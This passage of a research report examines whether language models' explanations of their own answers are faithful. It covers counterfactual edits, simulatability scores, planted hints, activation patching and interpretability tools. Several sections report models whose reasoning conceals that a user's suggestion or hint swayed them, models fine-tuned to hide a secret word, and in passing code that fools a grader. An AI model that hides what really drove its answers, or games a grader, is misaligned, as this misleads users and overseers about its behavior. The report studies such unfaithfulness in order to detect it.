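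It is less clear when the right begins. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Article 86*, gives 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide, *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. That suggests the right already applies. But the rule that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections, so it is uncertain whether someone refused a loan before December 2027 can rely on the right.

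Article 86 requires the organization to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". It doesn't mention counterfactuals or require advice. If a bank told Alice only about her income and years of work, the explanation would be valid and she could act on it, but the bank would struggle to argue that it had covered the main elements of a decision that also depended on her gender.

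## Testing whether the explanation predicts behavior on other inputs

An auditor could show that the bank's explanation to Alice is incomplete by running the model on a copy of her application with only her gender changed. If only income and years of work mattered, the decision would stay the same. A valid edit shows how the model behaves on two inputs, but people infer a general rule from it. The better test is whether that rule holds on inputs that weren't used to find it.

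Many rules can fit a single contrast. The effect of adding "son" to the parent's message, for example, fits at least three rules, which make different predictions about new messages:

| Rule | "my 12-year-old daughter" | "my son's 12-year-old dog" |
|---|---|---|
| The model assumes an animal unless the message makes clear that the patient is human | children | dogs |
| The word "son" triggers advice about children | dogs | children |
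| Any extra word next to "12-year-old" triggers advice about children | children | children |

Sampling replies to these two messages would rule out at least two of the three rules, but it would not prove the remaining one. If the reply about the daughter gives advice about children and the reply about the dog gives a warning, the model may be responding only to a family member mentioned right after the age. A message about "my 12-year-old pupil" would test that.

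Karvonen and colleagues published the full record of an investigation into Gemma's coding mistake, and it shows that a single contrast can suggest an explanation that fails on other inputs. Renaming both parameters, `max` and `min`, nearly eliminated the mistake. Someone who saw only that result might blame the name `max` and expect the mistake to continue as long as that name stayed. But Gemma gave the right range about 93 percent of the time when only `min` was renamed, to `offset`, and about 83 percent of the time when only `max` was renamed. The mistake depends mostly on the two names appearing together.

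### Counterfactual simulatability

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to explanations that models give in words. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets a reader predict the model's outputs on related inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model answers that penguins can't, the explanation has failed, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

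The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to settle, ten per explanation for the yes-or-no questions.
3. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infer how the model will answer each new question. If the explanation doesn't settle a question, they set it aside.
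4. The researchers run the model on the remaining questions and compare its answers with the predictions.

This test grades a verbal explanation, using counterfactual inputs as the test questions. One could grade a contrastive edit the same way, by showing people the edit and its effect instead of a verbal explanation.

Let C be the set of new questions that the explanation settles, h(x′) the reader's prediction and f(x′) the model's answer. Chen and colleagues calculate two scores:

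precision = share of questions x′ in C for which h(x′) = f(x′)

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

An explanation is general if it applies to a wide variety of questions, and precise if it leads to correct predictions. The researchers found no correlation between generality and precision.

In one case, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find. Across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, average precision on yes-or-no questions was between 77 and 84 percent.

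Chen and colleagues also had people rate how factually correct and coherent the explanations were, which is close to what this report calls persuasiveness. These ratings had a correlation of about 0.01 with precision, compared with about 0.39 between different people's ratings. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more predictive.

### Subtracting what the predictor already knew

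Precision of around 80 percent is only weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the models answered about 76 percent of the original questions correctly. A reader who knew the right answers and assumed that the models did too might have predicted nearly as well without any explanations.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, Mayne and colleagues correct for this by having a predictor guess twice. The predictor, another language model, sees the original question, the answer and the new question, and predicts the model's new answer. It then predicts again with the model's explanation in view. If A is the share of correct predictions, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

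NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so NSG is 0.30. The explanations reduced the number of errors by 30 percent. If accuracy fell to 0.74 instead, NSG would be −0.30.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most of the inputs described people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might resign. The inputs in each pair differed in at most two fields, which makes the test less dependent on what the predictor knows about the model's beliefs. That knowledge can matter more when the inputs are less alike. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether it will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing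 what it believes a dollar bill weighs, which isn't in the explanation.

Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. NSG varied more by subject than by model, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes. Even perfect explanations would not reach an NSG of 100 percent, because the models' answers are partly random. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent for the model's own explanations.

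Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new answer wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15 percent for the smallest Qwen model and between 6 and 9 percent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models with reported figures. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve.

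This contradicts the stated principle but doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 follows a rule of sparing women, because the pair is again only one contrast. The models answered each input only once, so some of the misleading cases may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation in this case because Claude Opus 4.5 did the same thing on the same dilemma.

### Predictors that take shortcuts

Using language models as predictors is cheap, but they can predict well for the wrong reasons. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) studied explanations of text classifiers, such as lists of influential words, rather than language models' explanations of themselves. A predictor typically saw examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted its outputs on new texts.

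In many cases the predictors seem to have simply classified the texts themselves. The researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50 percent. Predictors given only a description of the task and the class names scored above 70 percent on several datasets, so they must have made the same mistakes as the classifier on at least 40 percent of the texts it got wrong. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions, and explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most when the classification was hard, such as telling annoyance from anger.

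Replacing the class names with labels such as Class_0 blocks this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that only linked each label to its hidden name, such as Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real method they tested, though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a dummy in any test that hides the names.

Subtracting a no-explanation baseline, as NSG does, largely answers the objection that predictors solve the task themselves, since they can do that with or without the explanation. A positive gain therefore shows that the explanations contained something useful. But a small gain doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were poor, because a predictor that doesn't use them will show almost no gain however good they are.

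The baseline does not correct for leaked information, because only the predictor with the explanation receives it. Mayne and colleagues didn't hide class names, so their explanations can't leak them. An explanation also can't improve predictions by repeating the model's original answer, because the predictor sees that answer with or without the explanation. But it can contain facts about the task that would help predict any competent model.

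*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured this with questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5 mini read a model's reasoning about one question, then predicted the model's answer to another question on the same passage. Reading Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's exact matches with Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points, but it also raised matches with other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. For example, if the reasoning mentions that a passage contains nothing about an Office of Eastern Medicine, that helps predict how any model will answer a question about the office.

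Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised exact matches by only 3 to 4 points, while a fixed template that named the most influential sentence in the passage raised them by 10 to 17 points.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check, replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Gemma 3. Across five families, the replacements kept between 88 and 95 percent of the gain. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. The models' own explanations may still be true, since models that give the same answer may have similar reasons for it.

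### People as predictors

The gain is much smaller when people make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4 percent without explanations to 63.4 percent with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. That is an NSG of about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

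Language models gained far more from explanations in the same study. Averaged over all the explanations and question types, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may have come about because the models could decline to answer. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5 percent of the time without explanations, which is below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss and suggests that it often declined. On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60 percent of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model predict behavior may not help a person.

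The volunteers' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For instance, one that mentioned free school lunches for eligible students helped with a follow-up about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were distracting. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

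### Planted hints

In the tests so far, nobody knows the real reason for the model's answer. Researchers can plant a known reason by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and running the model with and without it. If the model answers B only when the hint is there, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that used planted hints acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

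This test reveals less about the newest models, because an explanation can't omit the influence of a hint that the model ignored. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But explanations can also leave out causes that nobody planted. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 replies, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the start of the list to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

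Models can learn to admit that a hint influenced them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model on its own chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering:

1. Run the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it.
2. Show a second model the reasoning and answer from the run with the hint, and have it predict the answer without the hint.
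3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Train the first model to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid the reasoning that didn't.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was minor, and it agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and the answer should be yes, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. Hase and Potts aim to make the model disclose in its reasoning that it follows hints, not to stop it from following them.

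They score these predictions with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the second model identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly labels as uninfluenced. Accuracy would be misleading. If hints change 16 percent of answers, a predictor that labels every answer uninfluenced is 84 percent accurate, but its recall is zero, so its G-mean is also zero.

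Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points. Hase and Potts also trained models in the same way on general questions, where the counterfactual was a related question rather than the same one without a hint, and the improvement was only 2 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from separately trained models and the second is ordinary accuracy. Predictions on the general questions were also typically about 75 percent correct before training, which left less room for improvement, but 2 points out of a possible 25 is still small. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the models answering more consistently rather than from better reasoning. Training on one kind of question did not help with the other.

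The training generalized poorly even to a different kind of hint. In one experiment, the G-mean rose from 34 to 72 percent for hints in favor of an answer, such as a professor's opinion, but only from 53 to 57 percent for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The training apparently did not teach the model to report its reasons in general.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

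Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of causes, using the labeled claims from CHIVE, their pipeline of automated experiments on prompts. Each example contains one of the model's own conversations and a yes-or-no question about an edit, such as whether renaming `max` and `min` would have changed what the model wrote about the function's range. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

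Both models improved considerably on claims from new investigations, including some about conversations from a source they had not trained on. The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Both scores were within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations and had no special training.

The models also improved on planted hints, which were not part of their training. The table shows how often they correctly judged whether removing a hint would change their answer. Half the cases were true and half false, so guessing would score 50 percent. The percentages follow from the error rates Karvonen and colleagues report.

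| Model | Type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

After training, the larger model still recognized only 11 percent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. Opus's scores on the exam questions may partly reflect its ability to solve them. The model's answer was more likely to be correct when a hint made no difference, so knowing the right answer helps identify those cases.

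Predicting the effect of a given edit has limited use because one can just run the edit. An open-ended explanation could name a cause nobody had thought of, but training models to write such explanations gave mixed results. When asked why it gave an answer, Qwen3.5-397B became better at citing the hint only when the hint was responsible, with accuracy rising from 59 to 68 percent, but Qwen3-8B did not improve.

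Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations for new investigations to five other models, which used them to predict the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations didn't help. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with confident claims about specific edits that often didn't work. The stronger predictors also had less to gain, since they already predicted well from the conversation alone.

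This seems to conflict with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found for every model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the tasks do. Explaining a verdict on a patient means saying which of a few listed facts mattered. To explain why a comedy turned dark, one has to find a single phrase in a long prompt, and readers may not even agree on what counts as a candidate. So a good score on tables of facts is weak evidence about explanations of a chatbot's odd replies.

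### Whether models have privileged access

A model trained on the results of experiments might learn only what any other model could learn from the same results. It has privileged access if it can also use information about its internal state that an outside observer can't get from its behavior. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested for this by training one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first model's behavior, using the same data. The first model predicted more accurately, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

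Karvonen and colleagues repeated this test with claims about edits, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each target model, they trained both models on the same set of about 24,000 examples about the target. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) found that models did have an advantage at predicting themselves, using the same two models and planted hints, while Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints and a different pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. They also suggest that, because the behavior was so varied, both models might still have been learning how the target usually behaves, and that a model's inside knowledge would become useful only after that.

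The swapped explanations provide some evidence of privileged access. Models' own explanations had an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than replacements from other families. Part of this advantage could come from a model seeing its own reasoning trace before it writes the explanation. But the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such trace, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

An advantage of this kind could come from similarity rather than introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by other researchers, who found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, and the researchers found no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain. Mayne and colleagues took their replacement explanations only from other model families, so their comparison can't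 rule out similarity as the cause. Explanations from a closely related model would be a harder test.

A model might also have learned facts about itself during training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights, so that common sense would not help anyone guess them. The models could then report the weights, but they may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences rather than observing how they made a choice.

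Other results suggest that models have little special knowledge of themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models and nine benchmarks, compares models' self-descriptions with predictions based on how other models behave, and concludes that the self-descriptions are generic.

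If models don't have privileged access, the parent has no reason to prefer the pet shop chatbot's explanation over one from a stronger model that reads the same conversation. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, an outside model with no special training predicted the effects of edits about as well as models trained on tens of thousands of experiments on themselves.

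## Comparing the counterfactual with the model's internal computation

An input counterfactual is a claim about two inputs and their outputs, for example that the pet shop's chatbot gives advice about children when the message contains "son". A mechanistic explanation is a claim about the computation between input and output, which can't be seen in the conversation. It might say, for example, that certain neurons represent the patient as a dog and that the warning depends on them. Examining the computation should make the model's behavior easier to explain, but someone can know that one of these claims is true without knowing anything about the other.

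### Two programs with the same outputs

Two programs could control a hallway light that should be on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Program A counts the switches that are up and turns the light on if the count is one. Program B checks whether only the left switch is up, then whether only the right switch is up, and turns the light on if either check succeeds.

| Left switch | Right switch | A's count | B's left check | B's right check | Light |
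|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0 | no | no | off |
| up | down | 1 | yes | no | on |
| down | up | 1 | no | yes | on |
| up | up | 2 | no | no | off |

Both programs give the same output for every input, so they have the same input counterfactuals, and no one can tell which program is running by flipping switches. For example, if only the left switch is up, flipping either switch turns the light off in both programs.

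An experiment on the internal computation would distinguish A from B. Forcing B's left check to "no" keeps the light off when only the left switch is up, but the light still comes on when only the right switch is up. Forcing A's count to a fixed value can't produce this difference, because the count is then the same in both cases.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small neural networks. In one, the units feed back into each other, while in the other, the signal passes along a chain. For any input, both networks have the same output probabilities after two steps, so setting the input and reading that output can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

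It is much harder to know that two language models behave identically, because nobody can test them on every prompt. A study by He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from each other only in their random starting numbers. All six models were at least 98.9 percent accurate at completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) to carry the answer, but each of the other models needed only two. This is weaker evidence than the light switches provide, because models that are equally accurate on one task may still respond differently to other prompts.

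### When a true internal account doesn't help with the prompt

A complete description of program B would reveal all its input counterfactuals, because anyone could work through the program by hand for any input. But researchers who study language models usually describe only a small part of the computation. If switching off a few neurons in the pet shop's model removes the warning about dogs, the parent still doesn't know whether those neurons were responding to the shop's instructions or to the words in the message, or would have been active regardless of the input.

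Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons of the last kind in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that was asked questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This doesn't show that the selected neurons store facts about capitals, because their values were nearly the same for every question, and giving them the values they had on other capital questions barely changed the model's preference. The answers depended on these neurons, but changing one question into another would have had almost no effect through them.

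Larger parts of a model can be just as uninformative. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. Such a circuit is necessary for its task, but we learn little from this about what distinguishes the task from any other.

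### Activation patching

Researchers can connect an internal component to a particular change in the prompt by activation patching, which moves activations from one run of the model into another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of":

1. Run the model on the Paris prompt. It answers "France".
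2. Run it on the Rome prompt and save its activations. It answers "Italy".
3. Run the Paris prompt again, but at one layer and one word, replace the activation with the saved one from the Rome prompt. Let the model finish its computation as usual.
4. See whether the answer has changed. If the model now says "Italy", the replaced activation carried information about the city that the answer depends on.
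5. Repeat this for other layers and words to find out where that information is.

A patch may also weaken an answer without changing it. To measure this, let m₀ be the model's score for "France" minus its score for "Italy" on the ordinary Paris run, and let m_S be the same difference after patching a set of components S. Yavuz uses this measure:

effect = (m₀ − m_S) / m₀

If the patch reduces the difference from 4 to 1, the effect is 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and an effect above 1 means the model now ranks "Italy" above its original answer.

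One can also patch in the other direction, putting an activation from the Paris run into the Rome run to see whether "France" comes back. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain that the earlier direction tests whether the component was necessary for the answer, and this one tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ if two components each carry the name of the city. The model then still answers "France" when only one is replaced, just as deleting one of two redundant lines from the pet shop's instructions leaves the warning in place.

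In a second experiment, Yavuz asked models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters a two-step question about *The Lion King*, which they answered with "Scar". Yavuz then patched 12 neurons, replacing their values with those from a simpler question about who the main character is, and the answer changed to "Simba". On 9 of 11 such two-step questions, the patch made Qwen3-1.7B begin its reply with the answer to the first step, while patching random neurons never did. But values from an unrelated question also greatly weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption, which patching from one prompt alone would not have revealed.

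### The second prompt

Activation patching needs a contrastive edit of the Paris prompt, here the Rome prompt, and the choice of edit limits what patching can find. Both prompts contain "is the capital of", so a component that responds to this phrase will have much the same activation in both runs. Swapping that activation will have almost no effect, even if the model could not answer without the component. To find the component, a researcher would need a second prompt that keeps "Paris" but changes the question.

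Patching therefore raises the same problems of choosing an edit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a second prompt that removes the relevant information and otherwise stays as similar as possible. If the edit is confounded, patching may locate the part of the model that responds to an unintended change. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that supplies a fixed counterfactual for each test input, so that researchers compare methods on the same contrasts. Setting neurons to zero requires no second prompt, but it can be very misleading, as Yavuz's capital questions show.

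Patching can in turn help interpret an edit. Someone who suspects that the chatbot mistook the child for a dog could first use other messages to find which activations distinguish people from dogs. They could then run the model with and without "son" and move only those activations between the runs at "12-year-old". If this changed the reply, the mistaken-species explanation would be much more convincing.

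### Many circuits for one behavior

A network can have several valid mechanistic explanations, just as a reply can have several valid edits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, the rule that a hallway light with two switches follows. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every circuit in it.

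Eighty-five circuits computed the rule perfectly on their own. Each was then interpreted by treating its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 interpretations per circuit fitted the neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

This test checks only whether part of the network could perform the task by itself. Like a reconstructed input, a circuit that passes may have had nothing to do with the actual output. So Méloux and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps, meaning that changing the neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the steps. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed, and together they matched the neurons in 159 different ways.

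The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, but no network in the size comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have this problem to a lesser degree, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

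Work on real language models suggests that separate sets of neurons can each be enough to change a model's answer. In Yavuz's experiment with two-step questions, the full group of 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, the group contained at least two non-overlapping sets that were each enough to change it.

Two circuit diagrams can look different and still describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by writing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits extracted using rare words differed from those for common words, but each circuit also worked on the other kinds of words. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy.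 Repeating the extraction with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and the same method correctly found circuits that did not transfer.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Some claims about a model's internals also remain true when there are several circuits for the same behavior. A study by He and colleagues tested claims such as "some set of at most three heads is enough to carry the answer", which holds whether one such set exists or many. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the study confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits with a controlled risk of error. Showing that a circuit is the only one for a behavior would need much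 more evidence.

### Whether reading activations helps predict behavior

CHIVE's labeled claims about the effects of prompt edits provide a practical test of what internal information adds. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimate the probability that a particular claim about it was true. In some runs, Opus could also query the model under study up to five times with one of three tools:

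- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about activations from another model.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation without needing a question.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at a given position, each with a short description.

None of the tools helped. The table shows how well each predictor ranked true claims about Gemma-3-27B above false ones, where guessing would score 0.5:

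| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

Gemini did considerably worse with either autoencoder. The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B was the model under study, or when Opus could make ten queries instead of five. Karvonen and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5, work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this made no difference.

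Opus did use the tools' output, which sometimes helped. In an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. Opus had to judge the claim that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change this recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can and can't generate text, so Opus inferred that the added requirement wouldn't help and correctly lowered its probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25.

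In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus. Someone asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

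The tools rarely connected a cause with its effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims, in which the edit had changed Gemma's behavior. Only 3 of these claims (0.6 percent) had a description, among those Opus requested, stating that the edited feature caused the behavior. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but Opus could already see both in the conversation. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. Adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised the score by only 0.001.

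The autoencoder also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. Opus may have taken the lack of an explicit causal statement as evidence against a causal link, even though such statements were almost always missing.

### How far the negative result reaches

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model's internals would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictors had to guess. The test didn't measure how useful patching is, or whether tools that examine a model's weights or circuits would do better. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without testing the edit.

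The behaviors were also fairly simple, and researchers could test the causes of all of them by editing the prompt, which is when they least need interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations that are easier to read with the tools. But they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on simple cases where researchers could check the answer.

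People often defend these tools by saying they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, the result suggests that choosing between explanations is often harder than thinking of them.

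The same kinds of tools do help with models that someone has fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic describes giving the oracle the activations at the marker where the model's reply begins and asking it for the word. Activation oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four tasks that involved uncovering what fine-tuning had added to a model.

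Karvonen and colleagues think these cases are easier because the hidden word appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. When Gemma misread the function with parameters named `max` and `min`, the cause was in the prompt, so finding those names in the activations doesn't show that they caused the mistake. Finding hidden words is therefore good evidence that a tool can detect unexpected content, but not that it can explain ordinary behavior.

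Anthropic acknowledges that activation oracles may also report their own inferences as the model's. Suppose a model's activations encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle may infer this from those facts and report that the model thinks the user is Irish.

### Tracing the effect of a suggestion

Internal methods are more informative when researchers already know which change to the prompt matters and want to know how it works. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion affects two models that reason before answering. Each prompt described a real dispute and asked whether its author was in the wrong. In one version, the user added that they thought the author was in the wrong.

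To keep chance differences in wording out of the comparison, Im and colleagues hold the response itself fixed:

1. Generate a response y to one of the prompts.
2. Place the same response after the prompt without the suggestion, x, and after the prompt with it, x̃.
3. At each position t, compare the model's probabilities for the next token, p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) and p(· | x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁). Any difference must come from the suggestion, because the rest of the text is identical.
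4. Train a small network, the edit module, to adjust the activations halfway through the model, so that the probabilities after one prompt become more like those after the other.
5. Find the positions where these adjustments matter most, and test them in the original model by activation patching.

They measure success by how much of the difference between the two sets of probabilities disappears:

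recovery = 1 − (average KL after the change) / (average KL before it)

Training the edit module to match the other prompt's activations worked much worse than training it to match the probabilities. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, recovery was 20.4 percent with activation matching and 47.8 percent with probability matching. For Gemma-4-E4B, matching the activations made the probabilities less similar. As with attempts to replace steering vectors with prompts, similar activations did not guarantee similar behavior.

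The most important positions were mostly in the question at the end of the prompt and at filler tokens (spaces, line breaks and punctuation), rather than at meaningful words in the reasoning. Patching the question and filler tokens in the original models recovered 16.2 percent of the difference for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random positions recovered much less. Im and colleagues conclude that the question and filler tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80 percent of the difference remains unexplained.

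The suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 72.3 to 62.5 percent. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that explicitly acknowledged the suggestion, though it may have missed some. The model would often have given the same answer without the suggestion, so the other responses didn't necessarily all conceal an influence on the answer. But comparing probabilities also reveals effects on wording. In one case, patching Gemma to remove the suggestion's influence made it more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious".

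Using a fixed response makes the comparison precise but somewhat artificial, because after a few sentences the model may be continuing text that it would hardly ever have written in reply to the other prompt. The probabilities show how the suggestion affects the next word at each point in this response. Finding out how a complete new response would have turned out still requires sampling.

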